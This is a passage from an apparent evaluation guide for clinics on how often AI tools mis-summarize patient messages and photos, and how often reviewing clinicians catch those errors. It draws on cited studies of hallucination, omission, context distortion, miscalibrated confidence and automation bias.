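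Ghosh and colleagues write that CLIPSyntel hallucinates less than the same language model given only text. They base this claim on two sample summaries and report no hallucination rate.

### MedSumm with and without the picture

Ghosh and colleagues did measure a hallucination rate for the later system, MedSumm. A doctor and a group of medical students rated summaries of about 300 queries, a random tenth of the 3,015. For each of five language models, they compared summaries made from text alone with summaries made from text and picture.

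| Language model | Hallucination rate, text only | Hallucination rate, text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.26 | 0.29 |

In the paper's results, only Llama-2 hallucinated less with the picture than without it. The other four models hallucinated slightly more, although the paper lists the hallucination rate among the measures that improved with the picture.

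These numbers don't show that pictures make summaries worse, either. The changes are between one and three percentage points, and the paper gives no error margins. If each rate is a share of about 300 summaries, its margin is roughly five points in either direction. The wording also suggests that the team drew its sample from the whole dataset. If so, most of the test queries would have come from the 80% used to train the models. The fairest reading is that nobody has shown that the picture reduced hallucinations in MedSumm.

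The evaluators still preferred the summaries that used pictures. The overall clinical score, which covers relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence, rose for all five models, including from 3.1 to 3.52 out of 5 for Llama-2. Automatic scores for overlap with the reference summaries also rose, but those references mention the picture, so a model without it would inevitably match them less well. A summary can score higher on both measures while containing more unsupported statements, so a clinic should ask a vendor for the hallucination rate separately.

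### Current models on clear photos

All five of MedSumm's language models are long out of date. In *Trick-or-Treat* (November 2026), Banerjee, Lee and colleagues tested three far stronger ones: GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. They used an image generator to make 80 clinical photos in pairs. In each pair, one photo shows a sign of disease and the other shows the same person with something that resembles it, such as acne instead of chickenpox blisters, or purple nail polish instead of fingers turned blue by lack of oxygen. Physicians approved the final pictures.

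When given only the lookalike photo, GPT-6 Astra wrongly reported a clinically significant abnormality in 37.5% of cases, Gemini 4 Argon in 35%, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 25%. When the photo showed a real sign of disease, Claude missed a significant abnormality most often, in 27.5% of cases, compared with 10% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.5% for Gemini.

A clinic should not expect these error rates across its whole inbox. The team chose the lookalikes to be difficult, and with 40 photos in each group the margins are wide. GPT-6 Astra's error rate was 37.5%, for example, but the true figure could be anywhere from 23% to 54%. The photos are synthetic, and another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did the scoring. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released slightly newer versions of their models. Still, patients often send a photo because they can't tell a harmless mark from a serious one, so lookalikes will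 not be rare.

Tests on real photos mostly involve older or cheaper models. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) assembled 5,811 hospital consultations with 46,405 photos and asked five models for the three most likely diagnoses. Given only the hospital photos, GPT-4.1 listed the correct diagnosis 24.65% of the time, compared with 48.6% on the public SCIN photos. The best of the four open models, a small version of MedGemma, scored 13.35% on the hospital photos and 39.5% on SCIN.

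Much of that drop is probably because the patients were in hospital and 44% had a severe condition, compared with fewer than 20% in the public collections. The cases in a family doctor's inbox should be easier, but dermatology staff took some of the hospital photos, and those are likely to be better than photos patients take themselves.

Dolphin and Knowles compared models with dermatologists on 78 of the SCIN cases. They set aside one of the three dermatologists at a time and checked how often that dermatologist, or a model, named a condition that at least one of the other two had listed. The dermatologists did so 74.4% of the time. From the photos alone, Gemini 3 Flash did so 68.4% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 56.8% and GPT-4o-mini 55.1%. Gemini and the dermatologists each matched the other two dermatologists' joint first choice exactly about 29% of the time. The 78 cases were harder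 than average, and the researchers left out the makers' top models because of their cost, so they regard the results as a minimum for what AI could do.

Eye and radiology cases appear no easier to diagnose than skin cases. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), GPT-5 at its medium setting reached a completely correct diagnosis in 35% of 63 skin cases, 40% of 60 eye cases and 31% of 679 radiology cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better on eye cases, at 43%, and Gemini 3 Pro trailed on all three.

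Naming the disease is a harder task than a summary requires, since "red, swollen eyelid" may be all the doctor needs. These percentages therefore apply more to tools that write a diagnosis into the summary than to tools that only describe what is visible. *ReXInTheWild* (Banerjee, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to description, with 955 multiple-choice questions about 484 ordinary medical photographs. But the pictures come from the medical literature, and choosing among given answers is easier than writing a sentence.

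### When other information changes what the model reports

A summary tool usually receives a photo with other material, which can change how the tool reads the photo. Banerjee, Lee and colleagues showed their three models each lookalike photo a second time, beside a real chest X-ray that suggested the disease in question. The rate of invented findings in the photos rose from 37.5% to 57.5% for GPT-6 Astra, from 25% to 45% for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 35% to 45% for Gemini 4 Argon, although Gemini's increase could be due to chance.

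The new errors tended to match what the X-ray suggested. GPT-6 Astra correctly described a port-wine stain, a harmless birthmark, when it had only the photo. When it also had an X-ray suggesting an injury, it called the same mark bruising. In another case, it first recognized pale-yellow nail polish, but described thickened, discolored nails after it saw an X-ray suggesting a disease that causes them. When the photo did show the disease, adding the X-ray reduced mistakes in all three models.

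Text can have an even stronger effect. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 chest X-rays with clinical text and asked whether each X-ray was normal or abnormal. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time. When the researchers replaced the text with text from a patient with the opposite result, its accuracy fell to 18%. When they kept the original text and replaced the X-ray instead, GPT-5 kept answering as the text suggested and still matched the original label 82% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro behaved almost identically.

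This behavior has a reasonable defense. GPT-5 scored 83% from the text alone and only 67% from the X-ray alone, so when the two conflicted, following the text was more likely to give the right answer. The models also had to answer "normal" or "abnormal" and could not report a conflict. Unrelated old reports, such as one about a knee, barely affected GPT-5, which suggests that it can ignore irrelevant text.

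If a patient writes that she thinks she has tonsillitis, and the tool then reports swollen tonsils in a photo of a normal throat, the doctor will take the photo as independent support for the patient's guess, even though the reported finding only repeats it. A useful tool would report that the photo does not match the message.

In the hospital study by Jiang and colleagues, adding the referring clinician's note raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 24.65% to 38.93%. But of the cases it had diagnosed correctly from the photos alone, the model got 32.8% wrong when the added note suggested no diagnosis, and 23% wrong when the note suggested one. Jiang and colleagues warn about misleading notes, but their comparison doesn't separate correct suggestions from incorrect ones, so it shows how much the model depends on the note but not how much harm a wrong note does.

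According to the leaderboard in saillab's *PSF-Med* (2026), leading models change their answers to about one in ten of the hardest medical image questions when someone rewords the question.

### Testing whether the model used the picture

Removing or swapping the image shows whether an answer depended on it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight openly available systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two of the systems received only the text. For questions about whether a finding was present, the researchers then replaced the X-ray with one from another patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite.

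Google's MedGemma 1.5 repeated 46.5% of its originally correct answers even though they were now wrong. Another medical model, LLaVA-Med, answered yes to every question regardless of the image. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The test did not include the leading commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A model that ignores the picture can still give consistent answers, so consistency is poor evidence that a tool uses the picture. *PSF-Med* (2026) found that the larger MedGemma-27B gave the same answer without the image 84% to 89% of the time. Its answers were also fairly stable when the wording changed, but the paper suggests that this stability may partly reflect reliance on language patterns.

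A high score on an image benchmark is also poor evidence that a model used the images. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six image and video benchmarks but withheld the images and videos. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. The team then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points. A vendor that advertises a benchmark score should be able to report the model's score without the images.

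Results from patient conversations are less clear. In *IMCBench* (Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), an AI playing a patient discusses a real skin photo with one of eight models. In the four models tested without the photo, removing it lowered the safety score by an average of 0.18 points on a five-point scale. Removing the health record lowered the score by 0.23. A cautious model can score well without the photo, because the score mainly rewards a firm referral to a professional and does not penalize unnecessary referrals. The small effect therefore does not necessarily mean that the models ignored the photo.

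### A guess written as a fact

A doctor could discount a weak reading if the tool indicated its confidence. To test this, Dolphin and Knowles had their three models rate confidence from one to five on all 318 cases with adequate photos. For the leading diagnosis, every model's average was between 4.1 and 4.2, with very little variation, and it hardly changed between cases the dermatologists found easy and those they found hard.

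Even when Gemini 3 Flash rated its confidence in a diagnosis five out of five, at least one of the three dermatologists had listed that condition only 67% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 47%. Dermatologists often disagree about such photos, so a mismatch does not prove the model wrong. But a rule that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor would fail, because the models almost never report low confidence. Lotfinia and colleagues similarly found that systems reading X-rays were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the part of the image that radiologists had marked.

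The word "possibly" helps only if the tool uses it more often for doubtful findings than for clear ones, so adding it to every finding would not solve this. These ratings give little reason to expect the tested models to make that distinction. Newer models may be better at it, and a clinic can check by testing them on photos for which it already knows the correct findings.

### Skin tone

Inflammation that looks red on light skin can look purple, brown or gray on dark skin, so a model trained mostly on images of light skin may miss it. Dolphin and Knowles cite audits that found consistent performance gaps between skin types in an earlier generation of skin software.

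It is hard to tell whether current models have closed those gaps. Dolphin and Knowles do not break down their results by skin type, and could have learned little from doing so because only about 18 of their 78 patients reported having one of the two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. Banerjee, Lee and colleagues also report only overall results. They varied the ethnicity of the people in their synthetic photos to resemble the US population, so only seven of the 40 were Black.

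Xenochristou and colleagues began with a better-balanced set of 285 images, of which 112 show the two darkest skin types and 85 the two lightest. Sets like this make it possible to compare error rates across skin types. Until vendors publish such comparisons, a clinic should ask for error rates by skin type and the number of patients behind each figure, because overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in a small group.

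### What a reviewer needs to find each error

These errors differ in what it takes to discover them. The table sorts them, using the sore-throat case for examples.

| What reveals the error | Kinds of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The summary alone | A finding that no photo could show, or one that clashes with the rest of the text | "Photo shows tonsils tender to the touch" |
| The photo, read with the patient's message | An invented, missed or misread finding; a condition outside the tool's range; a blurred, missing or plainly wrong photo; a reading that follows her words and not the picture | "Swollen tonsils" when the photo shows a normal throat |
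| The patient herself | A sign that the photo hides or distorts, or that requires touch or a test; a clear photo of someone else | An abscess that her tongue hides in the picture |

A reader who sees only the summary can catch few of its errors. One of the synthetic photos from Banerjee, Lee and colleagues shows a lump under the skin. Once Gemini 4 Argon was also given an X-ray that fitted rheumatoid arthritis, it described the lump as "firm-appearing". A careful reader might object that a doctor has to feel a lump to know it is firm. Vague wording can also be a warning. When dermatologists rated MedGemma's answers on a small sample of hospital photos, the descriptions averaged 4.25 out of 5 for detail when the diagnosis was correct and 1.23 when it was wrong. But the findings that newer models invent are often quite specific, so a detailed description should not reassure anyone.

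A reviewer needs to see the photo to catch most of the measured errors. These include nearly all of CLIPSyntel's 130 wrong labels per thousand, since the wrong condition usually fits the patient's story. The reviewer also has to be competent to judge the photo. A family doctor can recognize nail polish, but may not be able to tell an unusual rash from a common one.

Some errors remain even after a specialist has studied the photo. On the 78 difficult SCIN cases, a dermatologist's first choice matched the joint first choice of two colleagues only 28.6% of the time. For a picture like that, the reviewer should arrange to examine the patient, because correcting the summary's wording is not enough. The son's throat is a simpler case. Examining the photo will not reveal the mix-up, but asking the woman when she took it might.

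## Errors from the patient's words and the medical record

Summary tools also make mistakes unrelated to images. They leave facts out, add facts, or change a fact's meaning by altering a word or two. Researchers have measured these errors in summaries of clinicians' notes, recorded conversations and simulated records. None of the studies with error rates cited below tested summaries of messages typed by patients, so the rates are only a rough guide to errors in those summaries. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

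### Kinds of text error

These invented examples use the woman with the sore throat:

| Error | What the source says | What the summary says |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Penicillin once gave me hives." | Nothing about penicillin |
| Hallucination | Nothing about a cough | "Sore throat and cough" |
| Changed severity | "It hurts a little when I swallow." | "Severe pain on swallowing" |
| Lost negation | "I have no trouble breathing." | "Sore throat, trouble breathing" |
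| Lost timing | "I stopped the ibuprofen on Monday." | "Takes ibuprofen" |
| Merged episodes | Her record contains a positive strep test from last year | "Sore throat, strep test positive" |
| Merged patients | "My son had a fever of 39°C." | "Fever of 39°C" |

Every error except the omission puts an unsupported statement into the summary, but researchers classify such statements differently. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, count a lost negation as a hallucination. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, call it an inaccuracy because the source contains the correct fact, and they reserve "hallucination" for cases where it doesn't. Anyone comparing two vendors' hallucination rates needs to know how each vendor defines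 the word.

Most of these errors have turned up in real use or in tests on real records. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected physicians' comments on an Epic tool that summarizes old notes. One physician wrote that a cardiology visit had recorded severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, but the summary listed it as moderate. The paper's discussion describes the opposite error, with moderate changed to severe. Understating the narrowing could delay treatment, while overstating it could lead to treatment the patient doesn't need.

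One summary that Williams and colleagues examined reported a negative bedside test for the cause of dizziness as positive. Two others presented a provisional plan as final.

GPT-4o also made timing errors when it summarized 31 phone calls in which doctors arranged to transfer patients with suspected heart attacks. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) report that two summaries listed events in the wrong order and seven included times that nobody had stated. Several times, a summary listed a drug as given when the referring doctor had only considered it or had it ready.

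In early trials reported in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and assigned old test results to the current visit. Showing the model three physician-written summaries of similar cases made both errors much rarer but did not eliminate them.

Merging two patients' information is easier to prevent when their records are separate. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that receives only one patient's data in each run. That precaution doesn't help with the message about the son's fever, because the message itself describes two people.

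A summary of a patient's message can also lose track of who observed something, an error the table leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited three commercial AI scribes. After a telephone call, two of the three recorded a physical examination, presenting what the patient said as the doctor's findings. If the woman with the sore throat writes "my tonsils look swollen to me", a summary that reads "tonsils swollen" makes the same mistake. Writing "patient reports swollen tonsils" avoids it and adds only two words.

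### Vague messages and mixed languages

Models often guess when information is missing from the source. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-4 notes from which software had removed identifying details, and in 15 cases the model filled in a removed passage. In one, it wrote that the patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. An emergency physician rated this the most dangerous error in the study. Ordinary notes don't have passages removed this way, so the count overstates the problem for them.

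Vague messages can leave out information that the summary needs. Suppose a patient writes, "It's back, and the tablets from last time didn't help." If the tool has access to her record, it may interpret "it" as the bladder infection from her last visit, when she means her throat. The summary would then be clear and specific but wrong. A safer summary would quote her words and state that she doesn't name the problem. Better still, the software could ask her before producing a summary, as Accurx does with its follow-up questions.

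A rigid template can lead to the same kind of guess. The instructions in the heart attack study required the number of minutes since the chest pain began, even if no one on the call had mentioned it. Wrenn and colleagues suggest asking only for times that the callers discussed.

Messages that mix languages can also be ambiguous. In Hindi, *kal* can mean either "yesterday" or "tomorrow", and the verb usually settles which. A patient who writes "Kal se antibiotic lungi" means that she will start the antibiotic tomorrow, but a tool that misreads the verb could report that she started it yesterday. The doctor might then conclude that the drug isn't working.

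It is unclear how often this happens. MedSumm compares summaries made with and without the picture, which doesn't isolate the effect of the language. Current models may well summarize most such messages correctly. A clinic whose patients write this way can estimate the error rate by having a bilingual clinician compare a sample of summaries with the original messages.

### How often text summaries go wrong

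Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments, most of which tested different instructions to GPT-4. Each experiment produced notes from 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Hallucinations appeared in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Doctors called an error major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment.

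Major errors made up 44% of hallucinations and 16.7% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that there were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84).

Those percentages look tiny beside the results of Williams and colleagues, who had GPT-4 summarize 100 real emergency visits. Of those summaries, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% omitted something relevant, 10% contained an inaccuracy and only 33% had no error at all. Much of the difference comes from counting sentences in one study and whole summaries in the other. A note in the first study had about 29 sentences. If each had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the share of notes with at least one would be

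1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 0.35, or about 35%.

Real errors probably cluster in the harder notes, which would make the share of notes with an error somewhat smaller. Still, a tool whose vendor advertises a hallucination rate of 1.5% per sentence may put a false statement in a third of its notes.

Most of the errors in the emergency summaries were minor, averaging 0.57 on a harm scale from 0 to 7. Many of the hallucinations were routine advice about when to return that wasn't in the original note but often suited the patient. If this advice and the filled-in gaps aren't counted as errors, the share of error-free summaries rises from 33% to 47%. The more harmful hallucinations included 11 cases in which GPT-4 reported specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged, which could leave a patient or family doctor waiting a long time for it.

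The instructions given to the model strongly affect how many errors it makes. In one of Asgari and colleagues' experiments, 25 notes contained 4 major hallucinations and 24 major omissions. These fell to 1 and 10 with revised instructions, which included telling the model to record allergies every time and to write "unknown" for missing details. When the team instead had the model extract a list of facts before writing, they rose to 25 and 47. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes, so they had an interest in showing that errors can be reduced. The increase in errors is also useful for clinics to know about, because it shows that a vendor's well-meant update can make the tool much worse.

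Kahl and colleagues ran the Epic evaluation at UC San Diego Health in August and September 2024. Ten physicians wrote comments on 147 summaries. Reviewers sorted the comments and found 71 instances of praise, 46 of missing information, 20 of confusing information and only 5 of hallucination. Another 27 concerned technical limits, mainly that the tool could take in only a few notes at a time, which newer models have largely overcome.

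Comments like these show what physicians noticed, which may differ from what was wrong. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, which describes a hospital's own system, has the same limitation. In 142 uses for summarization, users reported one hallucination, a statement that a patient was being considered for palliative care. The true number may be higher, since the count depends on busy physicians noticing and reporting errors.

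Newer tools still make these mistakes. The scribe audit that Fox and colleagues describe covered 565 notes from 142 consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication, which could hurt the woman with the sore throat. According to *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, scribes most often leave out psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms that patients report. Patients' messages consist largely of reported symptoms and personal circumstances, so a clinic should check summaries of them for the same omissions.

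### AI summaries compared with clinicians' own

Clinicians also make mistakes in summaries. In three studies, clinicians rated AI-written and clinician-written summaries of the same case without knowing which was which.

Golchini and colleagues compared one-sentence summaries of 99 emergency patients, like those that open an emergency physician's note. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had GPT-4 and clinicians write summaries of about 100 words from 70 simulated GP records. Mehri and colleagues compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries at a Dutch university hospital. An Epic tool running GPT-4o wrote the AI versions, and two clinicians rated each pair.

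| Study | Measure | AI | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golchini and colleagues | Accuracy, out of 5 | 4.18 | 3.40 |
| Golchini and colleagues | Completeness, out of 5 | 3.69 | 3.25 |
| Golchini and colleagues | Clinical utility, out of 5 | 3.88 | 3.21 |
| Shemtob and colleagues | Overall rating, out of 10 | 7.00 | 7.39 |
| Mehri and colleagues | Median completeness, out of 5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mehri and colleagues | Both reviewers would trust it | 85.3% | 95.5% |

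The emergency study had the best result for AI. Reviewers praised the AI summaries for keeping to the chart and getting dates right, and some faulted the physicians' summaries for details that the chart didn't support. The physicians wrote theirs during real shifts, with the usual interruptions, so the AI summaries were compared with what a colleague would have read.

But the design also helped the AI, because reviewers judged both versions against the same old notes the model had used. Anything a physician had learned at the bedside therefore looked unsupported. For this reason, the researchers regard the AI's lead as a likely upper limit. Only one reviewer saw each case. Overall, reviewers modestly preferred the AI version, choosing it 50 times and the physician's 38 times, with 11 ties.

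In the GP study, the clinicians did slightly better than the AI. Raters counted 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. They found the AI less likely to omit important information but more likely to include superfluous information. Raters agreed that nothing was superfluous in 91.9% of ratings of the clinicians' summaries, compared with 40.5% for the AI's.

Raters guessed the author correctly about 90% of the time, so the blinding largely failed. Any prejudice against AI could therefore explain some of the small gap in the overall score. The clinicians also took a median of seven minutes to read each record before summarizing it. Few GPs could do that in a ten-minute appointment, so their everyday summaries would probably be worse.

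The Dutch result is less favorable to the tool, at least on completeness. Both reviewers rejected nine of the AI versions and none of the physicians'. Twenty AI versions scored two or less out of five for completeness, half of them because they left out the course of the illness. Length may be part of the reason. The physicians wrote 40 to 966 words depending on the patient, while the AI versions were all between 68 and 176 words, which may be too few for a complicated hospital stay.

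The two versions scored about the same on correctness, the AI versions were more concise, and the total scores were the same. The reviewers noted no hallucinations, but they didn't have the patients' records. They could have caught an implausible statement, or perhaps one that contradicted the other version, but not a plausible statement that was made up. The lack of reported hallucinations is therefore much weaker evidence than the Dutch completeness scores.

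These studies don't show that AI summaries are generally better or worse than clinicians', but they do show that a human-written summary is not a gold standard. All three compare AI summaries with clinicians' summaries, a choice few clinics face when handling patient messages. Today the doctor reads the sore-throat message itself, without a summary, so the fair test is whether she decides as well from the AI summary as from the patient's own words.

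### Why a missing fact is harder to check than a false one

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to find than additions. If a summary reads "sore throat and cough", she can check the message for the cough. If the patient also reported a reaction to penicillin, the summary "Sore throat for five days. Asks about antibiotics." is true and looks complete, and nothing in it points to the missing reaction. To find the omission, she has to read the whole message, decide which facts matter and check whether each one is in the summary.

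Reading a three-hundred-word message in full takes a reviewer a minute or two, but reading the full record of a hospital stay is not feasible. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) report in *OmitEHR* that the average record in their Stanford study had about 580 sentences, too many for their own reviewers to read in full.

Researchers built software that learned from past summaries which sentences physicians tend to include, and used it to flag important sentences missing from new ones. Two physicians reviewed up to ten flagged sentences for each of 25 hospital summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer than GPT-4, though Google has since replaced it. In 24 of the 25, both physicians confirmed at least one meaningful omission. The physicians could have missed other omissions, because they saw only what the software flagged. The count of 24 could also be too high, because each flagged sentence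 came with an AI-written explanation of its context and there were no decoys to reveal a reviewer who agreed too readily.

Physicians also disagree about what counts as an omission. Of the 250 flagged sentences, at least one physician considered 141 to be meaningful omissions, but both did so for only 71. This disagreement makes it hard to hold a vendor to an omission rate. A clinic can partly avoid the problem by deciding in advance which facts every summary must cover, such as allergies, current medicines and trouble breathing or swallowing.

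Using a second AI model as a checker doesn't solve the problem on its own. Fox and colleagues at Composo, which runs such checks itself, removed, added or altered single facts in clinical notes and asked AI models to tell the damaged note from the intact one, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Across eight ways of asking, the models scored 79% to 94% on added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% on omissions.

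The models detected omissions better when they first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two versions caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones. Listing facts first had worsened results when Asgari and colleagues used it to write notes, so it seems more promising for checking summaries than for producing them.

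The gap between detecting omissions and detecting factual errors may be smaller for people than for machines. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with drafted replies to patients in which physicians missed omissions and factual errors about equally often. They missed most errors of both kinds. One explanation is that reviewers who don't open the source are unlikely to catch either kind.

A fixed layout can make some omissions visible. If every summary has a line for drug allergies, the tool has to write something there, and "not mentioned" prompts the doctor to check. Writing "none" would be dangerous unless the patient had said they had no allergies. The layout only helps with facts that someone thought of beforehand, so a summary can still leave out an unusual detail, such as a recent trip abroad.

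### What does not carry over to image-based tools

The error rates and ratings above come from written text and transcribed speech. Golchini and colleagues included imaging reports, but a physician had already described the scans in words. The Dutch tool likewise received imaging findings only if someone had written them in the notes.

A tool that reads photos still has to process the patient's words, so it can make all the same text errors. The frequency of those errors may change, because misreading a photo can also alter how the model interprets the message. A low hallucination rate on text doesn't show whether a photo finding such as "swollen tonsils" is right, and the AI's good performance against emergency physicians doesn't suggest that it would match them at assessing a throat.

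Methods for checking a summary against text work less well for images. Software can link a sentence in a summary to the sentence in the patient's message that supports it, and the doctor can compare the two in seconds. For a finding from a photo, software can link only to the photo or a region of it, and the doctor still has to interpret the image.

Omissions are harder still to define, because a photo has no sentences to compare with the summary. One doctor might want every spot on the tonsils mentioned, while another might want only signs of an abscess. Before a clinic can measure what an image tool leaves out, its clinicians have to agree on which visible signs the summary must report.

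## How often reviewing clinicians catch errors, and what helps them

Reviewing clinicians miss many of the errors in AI-written text, including dangerous ones. In a 2025 simulation, primary care physicians corrected only about a third of the faulty AI-drafted replies they received, a share called the catch rate. Most of the evidence comes from drafted replies, radiology and written diagnostic cases, so it is only indirect evidence of how well a doctor would check an AI summary of a patient's message and photo.

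### Four errors in eighteen drafts

Biro and colleagues ran the simulation with 20 physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician handled 18 patient messages, all with an AI-drafted reply. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four:

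- a typo in a drug's name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the child's ketoacidosis. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. On average, physicians missed 66.6% of the errors.

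Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent the faulty draft unedited, so roughly four to eight others edited it but left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as proof of careful review would wrongly count those replies as well checked.

The physicians' opinions of the drafts were also unreliable. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use, although all but one had sent at least one faulty reply.

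The catch rate of one third is a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 physicians and four errors. The physicians also knew that no real patient would read their replies, which may have made them less careful. No group answered the same messages without AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own.

Comparing a two-line summary with a patient's message takes less medical judgment than deciding whether a reply gives good advice, so a doctor who makes the comparison might catch more errors than the physicians in the simulation did. But a doctor who reads only the summary lacks the patient's message, which those physicians had.

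### Other measurements of checking

*One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI scribes, cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians and the vendor's automated reviewer checked the same AI-written notes. The clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes, while the automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4%. Some of those flags may have been false alarms, and the vendor benefits from a low score for unaided clinicians because it sells automated review. Still, the gap is consistent with the simulation.

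Reviewers do much better with notes dictated through speech recognition. *For the record*, an overview of speech-based clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a drop of about 88%. This is probably because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, whereas a false statement from a language model usually fits. If so, reviewers' success with dictated notes is weak evidence of how well they will do with AI summaries.

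In daily work, some AI text does not get a full check. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 professionals at a Romanian hospital. Of these, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries. They estimated that they checked 70% of the outputs line by line. Nearly two-thirds had found an error that could have affected a patient if it had entered the record.

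Users who trusted the tools more reported checking less. Users who had found a clinically relevant error reported checking 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for other users. Seeing an error may make people more careful, or careful people may find more errors.

Clinicians estimated all of these figures themselves, and people may overstate how carefully they work. The 30% without a full check may include routine documents that a user can reasonably skim. But a clinician who reads every line of a summary without opening the source will probably miss what the summary leaves out.

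### Radiologists with the image in view

Reviewers need to see the photo to catch most image errors, but they can still miss errors when they see it. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which readers rated mammograms after being given suggestions presented as an AI's. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The results show how strongly a wrong suggestion can affect someone who is looking at the mammogram, but not how often a real tool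 would mislead a radiologist, because the researchers invented both the AI product and its error rate.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, April 2026) reports a trial using material closer to AI-written summaries. The researchers asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The other three saw text that GPT-4 had written about the same case and images, in one of three formats. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

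| What GPT-4 wrote | Cases where its leading diagnosis was wrong | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5 of 20 | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 7 of 20 | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | 30% |

The rates are given as ranges because Spitzer and colleagues separated wrong diagnoses with a sound explanation from those with a faulty one. Each rate is based on a handful of cases, and the cases GPT-4 got wrong varied by format. Some radiologists would also have reached the same wrong diagnosis without help. Even so, the high rate for ranked lists is a warning for clinics considering tools such as Dermflow, which produce such lists.

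Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning also scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. A tool can therefore make doctors more accurate on average and still lead them into errors they would otherwise have avoided.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue and their accuracy got worse after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations. This figure does not show how often the pathologists caught the AI's mistakes, because it counts all observations made with AI, including those where the AI was right. It would be low for any tool that is seldom wrong.

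### Why reviewers miss errors

#### Automation bias

Automation bias affects even doctors trained to question AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI, diagnosed six written cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

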